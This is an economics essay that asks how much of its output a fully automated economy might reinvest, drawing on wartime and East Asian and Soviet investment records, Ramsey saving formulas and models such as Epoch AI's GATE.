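An authoritarian government could try to do without consent. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why such governments might have a structural advantage. They could expand industry fastest even if they lost the race to build human-level AI. Duvenaud similarly warns that democracies with millions of unemployed people campaigning for more redistribution could be at a disadvantage against governments that restrict civil liberties.

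The advantage could be large if the reinvestment shares were far apart. Suppose a democracy automates first and has twice the output of an authoritarian rival, but reinvests 45 per cent of its output while the rival reinvests 70 per cent. If the ratio of capital to annual output is 3, the rival grows 8.3 percentage points faster and catches up in about eight years. If the ratio is 1, it catches up in less than three years.

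The wartime shares support this less than they first seem to. The three highest peaks belonged to Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union, but counting only what each country paid for itself, Germany's peak was 6 points above America's instead of 29. With a capital-to-output ratio of 3, a country that reinvested 6 points more of its output than a rival twice its size would take 35 years to catch up. The Soviet Union's peak was 12 points above America's on the same measure, a gap that would cut the time to about 17 years, but unlike America, it was fighting an invader on its own territory. Britain, a democracy, stayed close to its peak for longer than any of the others.

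An authoritarian government would also have to want the growth. Soviet planners held down consumption to build heavy industry, but a ruler who did not need the public's support could just as well spend the output on weapons, palaces or a larger police force. Binder's comparison with oil states shows that such rulers could ignore what their people wanted, but it does not show how they would spend the output.

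Authoritarian countries may have their clearest advantage in construction. Shulman notes that legal limits on building have raised house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times what the houses cost to build, while China and Dubai have put up whole cities very quickly. He expects intense construction wherever governments permit it and the profits are high enough. Trammell mentions that American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states. An authoritarian country could therefore attract automated factories paid for by savers in democracies, without persuading or forcing its own people to consume less. But the foreign owners would have to trust its government not to seize the factories later.

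### When people fear the machines

In 1942, making more weapons was the obvious response to the danger. In an automated economy, people might see the machines as the danger, and then greater fear would make them want less investment.

In 2026 the American government temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its release. Binder attributes the decision to the hacking abilities of such models. The controls show that a government may act against a leading company in its own country, even when a lot of money is at stake. They are weak evidence that a government would limit investment, since they were brief and applied to exports, not to the construction of data centres or factories. Governments can also use export controls to stay ahead of other countries.

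Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of automation but not stop it. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, he argues, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to give it up, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI to run them. He may underestimate how long a few countries could hold others back by controlling the supply of advanced chips and machine tools, but that control would have to last as long as the agreement.

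How much a country would lose by stopping alone depends on how fast its rivals are growing. If it paused for a year while an equal rival doubled its output, it would end the year with half the rival's output. If the rival grew by 10 per cent instead, the country would be only 9 per cent behind. So the pressure to continue would be greatest when growth was fastest, which is also when people would have the least time to find out whether the machines were safe.

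## Peacetime economies that kept investment very high

The main powers held their wartime shares near the peak for a few years at most, but some peacetime economies have kept investment high for decades. China invested more than 40 per cent of its output in every year but one between 2004 and 2024, not far below the American wartime peak of 45 per cent. Such economies are better evidence than the war of how long an economy can keep investment high, because they spent the money on factories, roads, power stations and houses that were still there the next year.

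### Four investment records

Statisticians measure investment as *gross capital formation*, which is spending on buildings, equipment and infrastructure plus any increase in stocks of goods. In the median country it comes to 23.4 per cent of output, according to Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment?*

| Economy | Peak share | Years above 35% | Years above 40% | Growth per year | Main sources of saving | How the period ended |
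|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2000–24 | 46.7% (2011) | 24 | 20 | Nearly 10% until the mid-2010s, 4.8% in 2025 | Company profits, household deposits at low interest | Slow decline, to 40.6% in 2024 |
| Singapore, 1960–2020 | 46.9% (1984) | 24 | 10 | About 8% | Compulsory pension saving, government, foreign firms | Fell after 1997, to 17% in 2003 |
| South Korea, 1960–2020 | 41.2% (1991) | 10 | 1 | About 8% | Foreign money at first, then domestic saving | Fell from 37% to 28% in the crisis of 1998 |
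| Soviet Union, 1950–85 | 33% (1980) | 0 | 0 | 5.7% in the 1950s, 2% in the early 1980s | State control of wages, prices and production | Growth faded, and the state broke up in 1991 |

The Asian shares are World Bank figures from IndexMundi's *China*, *Singapore* and *Korea*. The counts for China after 2020 use FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for China* and CEIC's *China Investment*. China's earlier growth rate comes from *China's Investment Rate* by Holz (2015), who also questions how reliable the investment data are. The 8 per cent figure, from the FRBSF Economic Letter *Does Singapore Invest Too Much?* (1997), is an average for several East Asian economies over the thirty years to 1997.

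The Soviet figures come from *Soviet Economic Growth* (Ofer, 1988), a survey of Western research. They exclude stocks of goods, which would add two or three percentage points and might take the share just above 35 per cent around 1980. The figures are in constant prices. At current prices the share stayed at 27 to 29 per cent from 1960, because investment goods became cheaper relative to everything else. Even that was above the 20 per cent or so that Ofer gives as normal for an advanced economy at the time. Ofer adds that very few countries had invested so heavily for so long.

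Some of this investment would do little to help an economy copy itself. The Lowy Institute's *China's high investment rate* divides Chinese investment in 2015–19 into 15 per cent of output by businesses, 17 per cent by the public sector and 13 per cent in housing. Without housing, the total was about 32 per cent. South Korean businesses also invested 15 per cent of output in the late 1970s, when the country's total investment was 28 per cent, so China's higher total came from public works and housing.

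### Whether any large economy has passed half

No large economy in these records has kept investment above half of its output for decades, and at national prices none of the four exceeded half in even one year. IndexMundi's *Gross capital formation (% of GDP)* lists only two countries above half in 2020, Antigua and Barbuda and Cabo Verde. Both are small island states that depend on tourism, and the pandemic had just cut their output.

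Singapore did invest more than half of its output on a different measure. The Penn World Table, an academic database, revalues every country's output at common international prices. FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Singapore* reproduces its figures, which put investment above half of output in 21 of the 28 years from 1970 to 1997, with a peak of 67.7 per cent in 1982. This measure gives a higher share when a country's investment goods are cheap relative to the rest of its output. Harrison's distinction between sacrifice and volume applies here too. Between 1970 and 1985, investment averaged 42 per cent of output at Singapore's own prices, which measure what Singaporeans gave up, and 57 per cent at the common prices, which attempt to measure the volume of goods they got for it.

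The volume figures look less reliable. They put Singapore's share at 46 per cent in 1960, compared with 11 per cent in the World Bank's data. They also jump by 14 points between 1992 and 1993, while the World Bank's figure rises by less than two. In any case, Singapore was a city of two to four million people that could buy its machinery abroad. For South Korea, FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities* exceeds half only in 1996, at 50.4 per cent. China's peak is nearly the same on both measures.

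Two of the four countries consumed less than half of what they produced. Domestic saving, which is output minus consumption, reached 51.1 per cent of output in China in 2010, according to IndexMundi, and was 55.6 per cent in Singapore in 1995, according to FAO's *Table A6.6*. Singapore invested only 34 per cent of its output at home that year, and the rest of its saving was a surplus of exports over imports. Its saving also includes the profits of foreign companies in Singapore, which Singaporeans could not have spent. An automated world economy could not run an export surplus, so it would have to invest whatever it did not consume.

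### How they secured the saving

Singapore made saving compulsory through its Central Provident Fund, which since 1955 has required workers and employers to pay part of each wage into the worker's own account. Members cannot withdraw most of the money until old age, although they can use it to buy a home. The fund lends its reserves to the government by buying bonds. In the mid-1980s contributions reached 50 per cent of wages, half from the worker and half from the employer.

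If wages were half of output, contributions at that rate would have come to a quarter of output, while Singapore was investing 47 per cent. Government surpluses, company profits and foreign firms had to supply the rest. Some members would also have saved without the law. Such a scheme would collect very little after full automation, because it draws on wages. If wages fell to 7.5 per cent of income, as in the earlier example, the same contribution rate would raise less than 4 per cent of income.

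China relied more on keeping income away from households. For many years the government limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits, and controls on moving money abroad left savers with few alternatives. Banks could then lend cheaply to companies and local governments. Economists call this policy *financial repression*. If a family has 100 in the bank at 2 per cent interest while prices rise by 3 per cent, it loses about 1 a year in purchasing power, and whoever borrowed the money gains. Low interest might discourage families from saving, but it raises national saving if the income moves to companies that invest it. Chinese companies also kept much of their profit instead of paying it out, and families saved heavily because they could not count on the state for pensions or medical care.

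This method would suit an automated economy better than Singapore's method would, because most income would go to companies first and a government would only have to let them keep it.

In 1960 South Korea's domestic saving was 0.6 per cent of output and its investment 10.5 per cent, so foreign aid and loans paid for nearly all of the investment. By 1988, according to IndexMundi's *Korea*, domestic saving had reached 41.2 per cent, more than the country invested. Investment then stayed above 35 per cent of output every year from 1989 to 1997. This was the country's longest run of very high investment, and it came after the return to democratic elections in 1987, under governments that voters could remove.

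The Soviet Union hardly needed its citizens to be willing to save, because the state owned the factories and decided how many consumer goods they would make, which limited what people could buy. Ofer reports that consumption, including free health care and schooling, fell from 73 per cent of output in 1928 to 64 per cent in 1950 and 55 per cent in 1980. In most other countries, consumption's share was at least ten points higher.

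### Growth from added inputs

An economy can grow because it uses more workers and machines or because it uses them better. Economists separate these two sources by giving each input a weight, roughly its share of income. With the weights Ofer uses for the Soviet Union, 0.62 for labour and 0.33 for capital, a country whose workforce grows by 2 per cent a year and whose capital grows by 9 per cent would grow by 4.2 per cent a year from added inputs alone. Any growth above that counts as growth in total factor productivity.

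Young did this calculation for Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in *The Tyranny of Numbers*. He found that the investment share had doubled, tripled or even quadrupled. Once he allowed for that and for the growth of the workforce, productivity had grown no faster than in some rich countries and some Latin American ones. In 1994, writing for a wider public, Paul Krugman compared East Asia with the Soviet Union of the 1950s and concluded that such growth could not last. Singapore, for example, had raised its investment share from 11 to 47 per cent of output and could not quadruple it again.

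Some of the dispute that followed was about measurement. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh objected that if Singapore was adding machines with little gain in productivity, the return on capital should have fallen steeply, but market data showed no such fall. Productivity estimates also depend on the weight given to capital. Ofer notes that assuming a 6 per cent return on Soviet capital instead of 12 raises estimated productivity growth in the 1960s from 1.5 to 2.1 per cent a year.

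Economists also disagreed about whether growth from added inputs ends badly. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that the Soviet Union had relied no more on added capital than Japan or South Korea had. Singapore and South Korea slowed down, as Krugman expected, but neither followed the Soviet path. Both became rich before their investment shares fell, and Singapore now invests 22.5 per cent of its output and South Korea 29.6 per cent (CEIC, *Singapore Investment* and *South Korea Investment*).

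Returns to investment fell in both the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet economy grew by 5.7 per cent a year in the 1950s, with investment starting the decade at 14 per cent of output. By the early 1980s it was investing about 33 per cent of output, at constant prices, and growing by 2 per cent a year. Investment for each extra unit of yearly output had therefore risen from about 2.5 units to more than 16. In China, an investment share of 40 per cent with growth of 10 per cent works out at four units of investment for each extra unit of output, while the latest figures, 40.6 and 4.8 per cent, work out at more than eight.

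Easterly and Fischer attribute the Soviet decline to the labour bottleneck. In their account, productivity grew steadily, but machines were unusually poor substitutes for workers, so each extra machine added less and less output. Ofer's figures are based on the assumption that machines could replace workers more easily, and on that assumption productivity stopped growing after 1970. The blog Nintil reports that a later correction of data errors in Easterly and Fischer's work found substitution to be much easier than they had thought, perhaps as easy as in Japan.

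If the Soviet economy declined because it ran short of workers to operate its machines, full automation would remove that cause. But if it declined because it used workers and machines badly, an automated economy could make the same mistakes.

### Industrialisation under Stalin

The Soviet drive of the 1930s was a harsh attempt to raise investment in peacetime. *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2014) describes how it worked. From 1927 the state took grain from villages at prices it set, and then forced peasants into collective farms. Peasants slaughtered their animals in response, farm output collapsed, and famine followed in 1932 and 1933. In the towns the government printed money to pay for new factories, controlled prices and rationed consumer goods. Between 1928 and 1940 about 30 per cent of the labour force moved out of farming.

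Even this government relaxed its demands within a few years. After the famine it reduced the grain quotas and allowed peasants to sell their surplus on free markets, and by 1935 it had ended rationing.

The Soviet Union's gain is hard to measure, partly because prices changed so much. Ofer cites estimates by Abram Bergson that output grew by 11.4 per cent a year from 1928 to 1937 at 1928 prices, but by only 4.9 per cent at later prices. Over nine years, output would rise to 2.6 times its starting level at the first rate and 1.5 times at the second.

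In 2003 the economic historian Robert Allen argued that heavy investment and ambitious production targets industrialised the Soviet Union quickly, because factories that did not have to make a profit hired peasants who had been adding little to farm output. He estimated that consumption per person rose in the 1930s, and gave collectivisation little of the credit. Ofer reports that household consumption per person fell between 1928 and 1940, though the country was rearming by the end of that period.

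Cheremukhin and colleagues build on Allen's data but reach a much less favourable conclusion. They find that productivity in both farming and industry was below its pre-1914 trend in almost every year. In their model, the Soviet economy grew because high production targets broke the hold of the monopolies that had restricted output under the tsars. They calculate that if Russia had removed the monopolies and changed nothing else, manufacturing output would have been at least a third higher than it was under Stalin, and farm output a quarter higher in the famine years. They also find no evidence for the "big push" theory that a poor country must invest in many industries at once to escape poverty.

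The comparison is biased toward the alternative because it assumes that some Russian government could have removed the monopolies and that earlier productivity trends would have continued after a world war and a civil war. But it still weakens the claim that coercion was necessary.

China's Great Leap Forward is a similar but shorter case. According to the Penn World Table, investment rose from 22 per cent of output in 1957 to 41 per cent in 1959, then fell to 13 per cent in 1962, after one of the worst famines in history. In both countries the state took grain and workers from farms that could not spare them. Robots need no food, and an automated economy would not have to take workers from farms, so it could raise investment quickly without this danger. It might still compete with people for land, water and electricity.

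### The Soviet military burden

The Soviet Union also carried the heaviest long-term military burden of any large economy in peacetime. Ofer puts defence at possibly less than 10 per cent of output in the late 1950s, about 13 per cent in 1970, and 15 to 17 per cent in the early 1980s, about three times the American share. These shares were far below any wartime peak, but the burden lasted for decades.

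These figures are estimates by outsiders. The CIA counted Soviet weapons and soldiers, worked out what they would have cost in the United States, and converted the dollars into roubles. It had to make two major revisions within a decade. One nearly doubled the rouble cost of forces whose dollar cost had hardly changed, and the other, in 1983, lowered the growth rate of weapons purchases. William Lee and Steven Rosefielde thought the agency mistook improvements in weapons for price increases and so missed much of the growth. Franklyn Holzman doubted that defence was becoming relatively more expensive. Counting internal security troops, civil defence and similar activities would add about two percentage points to the share. Ofer says every estimate nevertheless shows an exceptionally high share.

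Defence and fixed investment together took about 41 per cent of Soviet output in 1970 and 43 to 45 per cent in the early 1980s. So a large economy devoted nearly America's wartime share to uses other than consumption and routine government, and kept the share at around 40 per cent or more for well over a decade.

Easterly and Fischer find some evidence that defence contributed modestly to the Soviet decline. The low return on Soviet investment helps to explain why the effect was small. In the early 1980s, each extra unit of output took 16 units of investment, so moving 10 per cent of output from weapons to factories would have added about 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth. In an automated economy with a capital-output ratio of 3, the same shift would add 3.3 points. A long arms race would therefore slow growth much more in an automated economy than it did in the Soviet Union.

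### Which problems would recur

The Soviet economy had another weakness besides the labour bottleneck. Ofer explains that when growth slowed, planners cut consumer goods first, so workers had less to buy with their wages and less reason to work hard, which slowed growth further. Full automation would remove this weakness too, because machines do not need consumer goods as a reward.

Ofer also blames the pressure to catch up with the West, which created shortages throughout industry and left no time for new technology or reform. A race between automated economies could put planners and investors under the same pressure. Ofer adds that central planning became harder as the economy grew more complex, because the information planners needed grew faster than the economy itself. AI could process far more information than Soviet planners could, but it would have to keep track of a far larger and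 faster-changing economy.

Waste would matter more in an automated economy than it does today. Soviet fishermen caught good fresh fish, which the state turned into often inedible canned fish, and the statistics counted the canning as added output. *The Myth of Output Collapse After Communism*, which gives this example, estimates that the reduction in such activity after communism was 9 to 20 per cent of output in most of the countries it covers. An automated economy could likewise report very high reinvestment while building machines that nobody needed. If it reinvested half of its output, with a capital-to-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5 per cent, it would grow by 11.7 per cent a year if all the machines were useful and by 8.3 per cent if a fifth were useless.

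There is less evidence of political fatigue than the wartime record would suggest. South Korea's boom was ended by a financial crisis, not by public demand for more consumption, and China's investment share has fallen only six points from its peak. This is probably mainly because consumption was rising in both countries. China's investment share rose from 34 per cent of output in 2000 to 47 per cent in 2010, but if output grew by 10 per cent a year, the output left after investment still doubled. In South Korea consumption fell from 99 per cent of output in 1960 to 59 per cent in 1988, but at 8 per cent annual growth total consumption rose fivefold. The Soviet Union could not offer households rising consumption in the 1930s, although living standards improved quickly for nearly three decades after 1950.

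An automated economy might not be able to offer fast-growing consumption at the start. One that produces 100, consumes 80 and has a capital stock of 300, with 5 per cent depreciation, would begin by growing at only 1.7 per cent a year. If people kept their consumption at 80 and reinvested all the growth, the reinvestment share would reach half in about eight and a half years. If they let consumption grow by 1 per cent a year, it would take about twelve. If consumption grew by 2 per cent a year from the start, the economy would never take off, because consumption would outgrow output and leave less to reinvest each year. Nobody would have to become poorer, but for a decade people would have to accept smaller gains than the Chinese or the South Koreans enjoyed during their booms. With 1 per cent consumption growth, output would be growing by nearly 12 per cent a year by the end of the twelve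 years, while consumption would still be growing about as slowly as it did in the Soviet Union in the early 1980s.

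## How much people would choose to reinvest

China, Singapore and the Soviet Union reached high investment shares partly because their governments limited what households could spend. If the owners of an automated economy could consume as much as they liked, the share they reinvested would depend on the return on new machines, their impatience, and how much they would still value extra consumption once they were rich.

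Economists usually study this choice with a model that the mathematician Frank Ramsey devised in 1928. The model has a simple solution in a self-expanding automated economy, because the return on capital does not fall as machines accumulate.

### The optimal saving formula

The *return* is what a unit of capital earns in a year after depreciation. In a fully automated economy it equals the maximum growth rate, because an owner who reinvests all earnings increases their capital at that rate. A return of 55 per cent is close to Binder's estimate for an economy whose plants run the same hours as today.

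*Impatience* is the rate at which people discount satisfaction simply because it comes later, and is often assumed to be 2 per cent a year. The *consumption-smoothing parameter*, or theta, measures how strongly people dislike having little now and much later. If a person's consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value to them of one more unit falls by theta per cent. If consumption doubles, that value falls to a half when theta is 1, a quarter when theta is 2, and an eighth when theta is 3.

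Suppose an owner's consumption is growing. Each year an extra unit of consumption becomes less valuable, by theta times the growth rate, and impatience reduces its value further. A unit that the owner saves grows at the rate of return. If the return exceeds the yearly loss of value, the owner gains by saving more, which lowers consumption today and makes it grow faster. The gain disappears when the two are equal, which gives:

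**growth rate of consumption = (return − impatience) ÷ theta**

In a steady expansion, capital grows at the same rate as consumption. Net reinvestment is then this growth rate times the capital stock, and net income is the return times the capital stock. Dividing one by the other gives:

**net reinvestment share = (1 − impatience ÷ return) ÷ theta**

The table uses an impatience rate of 2 per cent. The last two columns assume a return of 55 per cent, and the gross share also assumes depreciation of 5 per cent.

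| Theta | Net share, 5% return | Net share, 28% return | Net share, 55% return | Gross share | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 62% | 64% | 67% | 35% |
| 2 | 30% | 46% | 48% | 53% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 31% | 32% | 38% | 18% |

At a 55 per cent return, owners would reinvest a gross share of output above the American wartime peak of 45 per cent if theta were below about 2.4. They would match Japan's 76 per cent only if theta were about 1.3. They would reinvest a fifth of output, as the United States does today, only if theta were between 7 and 8.

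### Why a high return does not guarantee high saving

With a theta of 2, increasing the return from 5 to 55 per cent raises the net share only from 30 to 48 per cent. Even an infinite return would not raise it above 50 per cent, because the formula can never give more than 1 divided by theta.

A higher return gives people a reason to save, since each unit they give up buys more later. But it also makes them richer in the future even if they don't save more, so they need the extra consumption less. With a theta of 1, these effects cancel out, so an owner with wealth of 100 consumes 2 a year whether the return is 5 per cent or 55 per cent, and reinvests the rest. With a theta of 2, the same owner consumes 3.5 a year at the lower return and 28.5 at the higher one, because their wealth will grow quickly even if they consume more now.

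The formula weakens the argument that profit alone would push the reinvestment share close to 100 per cent. Investors may compete fiercely for the best projects and still spend half of what they earn. But the formula also gives little support to the view that people would keep reinvesting a fifth of output once machines could do all the work.

### When the formula does not apply

The formula requires a constant return, which the labour bottleneck prevents today. Shortages of land, energy or minerals could make the return fall in an automated economy too.

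The formula also holds only if all income comes from capital. People who live on wages or transfers may save nothing, in which case the formula would apply only to the owners' income. If owners received 70 per cent of net income and reinvested 48 per cent of it, while everyone else consumed everything, the country as a whole would reinvest 34 per cent of its net income.

The formula also puts no limit on how far or how fast people can cut their consumption. With a theta of 1, an economy that produces 100 and consumes 80 would have to start by consuming about 3, which nobody would accept. Suppose instead that people refuse to consume less than 80, and that industry can change what it makes instantly. With a theta of 2, consumption would stay at 80 for a little over three years, until output reached 168. By then the gross reinvestment share would have risen from 20 to 53 per cent, where it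 would stay. Refusing to cut consumption would therefore only delay the high share.

With a theta of 1, the same people would keep consumption at 80 for more than nine years, until output was 24 times its starting level. Hardly anyone would wait that long for a better life, which is a reason to doubt very low values of theta.

If theta is below about 0.96, the formula gives a net share of more than 100 per cent. No plan is then best, because people would always gain by postponing consumption for another year.

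Finally, the formula describes a household that lives forever, or that cares about its descendants as much as itself. A seventy-year-old with no heirs has less reason to save than the formula implies.

### Estimates of theta

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) collects several estimates of theta for a model of AI automation. Its main source is a 2015 meta-analysis by Havránek and colleagues, which pools 2,735 estimates of the inverse of theta, a measure of how people's consumption growth responds to interest rates. The American average is 0.594, so a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate makes consumption grow about 0.6 points faster each year. That corresponds to a theta of about 1.7.

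| Basis for the estimate | Theta | Net share at a 55% return |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, economics studies (preferred estimate) | 1.2 | 80% |
| A widely used model of the American economy | 1.5 | 64% |
| Average of American estimates in the 2015 meta-analysis | 1.7 | 57% |

All these values imply a share well above the American wartime peak. But the review behind the first row, by Elminejad and colleagues, found much higher risk aversion in studies of financial markets than in studies in economics. If theta were 3 or more, the net share would be at most 32 per cent.

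The estimates disagree partly because theta measures both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much they dislike risk. Erdil and colleagues explain that a person with a theta of 2 would be indifferent between keeping their present consumption and taking an even bet on doubling it or losing a third of it. The same person need not feel equally strongly about consuming little this year and more next year, but the formula uses one number for both.

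Theta may also change as people get richer. The meta-analysis finds that people in richer countries, and in countries where more people own shares, respond more strongly to interest rates. Erdil and colleagues infer from it that each doubling of income adds roughly 0.13 to the inverse of theta. If that continued, three doublings would lower theta from 1.7 to about 1, and the net share would rise from 57 to 95 per cent. Differences between countries are weak evidence about what one country would do as it became eight times as rich, but they do suggest that the owners of capital, whose choices would matter most, may have a lower theta than the average household.

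All these studies observed people whose interest rates changed by a few percentage points. Nobody has observed a whole society choosing how much to save at a return of 55 per cent.

### What GATE implies

The research group Epoch AI built the GATE model to connect spending on AI with automation and growth. In it, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The planner chooses the split that maximises total satisfaction from consumption over time, with a theta of about 1.5 and impatience of 5 per cent a year.

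That level of impatience may be too high. Erdil and colleagues base it on rates that governments use to compare costs and benefits in different years. Those rates usually already allow for people being richer later, and GATE allows for that again through theta. This makes little difference in the simple formula. With a theta of 1.5 and a 55 per cent return, raising impatience from 2 to 5 per cent lowers the net share from 64 to 61 per cent.

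The planner in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) invests far more in AI than anyone has done. The best level of AI investment for 2025 comes to $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. The world saves about 27 per cent of its output, so total investment would be around half of output if AI investment came on top of everything else, and much less if it replaced other investment.

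The planner invests so much because the possible gain is very large. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let machines produce what those workers produce and much more. An investment equal to half a year of these wages can be worthwhile if it brings full automation forward. The gains also start before full automation. In GATE's standard run, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks.

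Potlogea and Ho then made the planner more cautious in two ways. They made it underestimate the returns to AI research by a factor of ten, to reflect the fact that a company that makes a discovery keeps only part of the benefit. This change alone barely affected investment in 2025. They also made the planner unsure how far automation could go, with an even chance that it would stop at 30 per cent of tasks. Computing power built for full automation might then go to waste, so the planner had a reason to invest less until it learned more. With both changes, AI investment fell to about 15 per cent of world output.

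Actual spending is still a small fraction of that. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the world spent around $200 billion on computing hardware for AI in 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan total capital spending for 2026 equal to about two-thirds of 1 per cent of world output.

Potlogea and Ho admit they cannot fully explain the gap. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or to tax unusually high profits from it. They may not know what automating physical work would cost, since it needs robots as well as computers. They may also dislike unfamiliar risks, assume the future will resemble the past, or copy one another. Or the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but say this must be weighed against the harm AI might do.

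Most of these explanations involve doubts about whether and when automation will happen, and who will profit. These doubts would shrink once machines were visibly doing most of the work, so low investment today is only weak evidence that people would reinvest little in an automated economy. It is stronger evidence against treating a planner's best choice as a forecast. Potlogea and Ho themselves thought it extremely unlikely that the world economy would grow by 23 per cent in 2027, as GATE's standard run predicted.

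The economist Seth Benzell makes a more basic objection in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode with Andrey Fradkin. GATE's planner does save less when the future looks rich, but Benzell suspects that real people would cut their saving even more. He also objects to using one representative household for the whole world. In GATE, the economy shifts from one in which workers earn two-thirds of income to one in which capital earns all of it, so different people would be deciding how much to save. Benzell thinks saving would depend on whether the income goes to patient or impatient people.

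### Whose saving pays for automation

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) gives each kind of income its own saving rate. Its model economy has ordinary capital, human workers and *artificial labour*, meaning machines that do workers' tasks but that people can own and accumulate like capital. *Breakaway* occurs when saving from capital and artificial labour income is enough to maintain both and keep extending automation. From then on, automation no longer depends on what workers save.

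Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and needs 20 to replace worn-out machines and automate further tasks. If owners save half of their income, breakaway comes when they receive 40 per cent of national income. If they save a quarter, their share must reach 80 per cent. If they save less than a fifth, breakaway never comes, even if they receive all of the income.

Breakaway and full automation can therefore come at very different times. An economy whose owners save heavily can reach breakaway while people still do many jobs. If owners save little, an almost fully automated economy could depend on the savings of its remaining workers. Automation could even reduce its own funding by cutting wages, and so workers' saving, before income from machines had grown enough to make up for the loss. Edhan and Hellman cite earlier work by Sachs and Kotlikoff that found a similar danger, in which displaced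 workers save less and the economy then builds less capital.

Surprisingly, they find that automation can help to fund further automation even when it reduces output. This can happen if companies hand tasks to machines before they have enough machines to do them well. Suppose that output falls from 100 to 98 but owners' share of income rises from 40 to 45 per cent. Owners who save half their income would then save about 22 instead of 20, so there would be more money for further automation even though the country was poorer. A high reinvestment share therefore does not always mean that investment is making people better off.

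Edhan and Hellman hold saving rates fixed to isolate the effect of the shift in income, so their model shows how much owners must save for automation to continue without workers' money, but not whether they would. The simple formula suggests owners would save enough. With a theta of 2, they would reinvest about half of their gross income, so breakaway in the example would come when they received roughly 40 per cent of national income. In Edhan and Hellman's model, an investor who looks ahead even starts to rely less on workers' savings while they are still useful, because falling wages will eventually shrink those savings.

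Farboodi, Koh and Xia (*Data-Driven Automation*, 2026) question whether the return would stay constant. In their model, AI needs data from each kind of work to do that work well, and companies collect the data as they produce. More production therefore improves existing machines and lets machines take over new tasks. If the capital stock is fixed, this process eventually becomes very slow, and a long tail of tasks stays with human workers because they remain cheaper. If households can save and add to the capital stock, growth accelerates without limit while wages stagnate in the long run. This happens even if capital wears out quickly and each additional piece of data helps much less than the one before.

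A return that keeps rising need not push saving towards 100 per cent, because it also makes people expect to become rich sooner. In the simplest economy in which output rises faster than capital, a planner with a theta of 2 would save no more than about half of net output. This share would change little if the return were much lower or higher than 55 per cent, as long as it stayed far above the rate of impatience.

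Farboodi and colleagues also find that companies ignore how their production adds to the economy's stock of data, so the return to a private owner could be well below the return to society. Halving the private return to 27.5 per cent would reduce the share of net income saved by an owner with a theta of 2 only from 48 to 46 per cent, so theta matters far more than whether owners receive the whole benefit of their investments.

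### New goods and satiation

The formula treats consumption as a single quantity, but people may tire of more of the same goods and still want new ones. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines people who can consume only horses, which they ride and use for milk and skins. Ten horses are better than five, but no number would give them the standard of living of a middle-class American today. If people could buy only more of what they already had, theta would rise as they became richer, and they would lose interest in saving.

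New goods can prevent this. Trammell uses the examples of pills that stop ageing and devices that produce intense pleasure in the brain to argue that rich people might give up less consumption for safety than economists expect. The same reasoning applies to saving, but the effect depends on when the goods arrive. People have a reason to spend now if a wonderful product is already on sale, but a reason to save if they expect it in ten years at a high price. Binder expects new consumer goods to lower saving, which is right for goods that people can already buy.

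Medicine shows how such spending could grow. Trammell says people spend a larger fraction of their income on medicine as they get richer, although that fraction has fallen slightly in the United States in recent years. If automated research produced many more treatments, people might want them right away, and that spending would count as consumption.

The formula already allows for a good deal of satiation. With a theta of 2, someone who consumes ten times as much as today has gained nine-tenths of all the extra satisfaction that any amount of consumption could bring. Under the formula, that person would still reinvest 48 per cent of net income, because at a 55 per cent return even a small gain requires little sacrifice. If theta rose from 1.5 to 3 as people became richer, the share of net income reinvested would fall from about 64 per cent towards 32.

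If people stopped wanting more of anything, the formula would give no useful answer. Owners would have no reason to consume the output or to save for later consumption. They would have to leave some machines idle, give the output away, or reinvest it for some other purpose.

### Fear of catastrophe and expropriation

People who think they may not live to enjoy their savings will save less. In the formula, a constant yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone has the same effect as more impatience. When returns are high, only an extreme fear of catastrophe would reduce saving greatly. With a theta of 2 and a return of 55 per cent, a risk of 5 per cent a year lowers the net share from 48 to 44 per cent, a risk of 10 per cent lowers it to 39, and a risk of 20 per cent lowers it to 30. At a return of 5 per cent, even a 5 per cent risk would make people run down their capital.

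People might react differently if they thought building more machines caused the danger. An owner who stopped building alone would hardly reduce the risk to everyone, and would fall behind the others. So owners might keep reinvesting even though they would all prefer a slower pace. They would need a law or an agreement to slow down together.

People might want such a law more as they became richer. Trammell explains that richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption, so they may accept slower growth in exchange for safety. He imagines a society that chooses to limit growth to "only 30% a year". Some output could also go to safety measures, such as defences against new diseases, which add to neither the capital stock nor ordinary consumption.

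Expropriation differs from catastrophe because the owners survive it. If owners expected the government to take a tenth of their capital every year, their return would fall from 55 to 45 per cent. With a theta of 2, they would still reinvest about 48 per cent of what they had left. The threat of losing everything at once would reduce reinvestment more, because owners might move their money abroad or spend it while they could.

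### Saving for power and status

The analysis so far assumes that owners save only to consume more later. Some might want wealth for the power or rank it brings, and the prospect of becoming rich would not weaken that motive. An owner who reinvested half of net income would soon fall far behind a rival who reinvested nearly all of it, like the slower of Binder's two countries. To keep up, the owner would have to save at the rival's rate, even if the formula gave a lower one.

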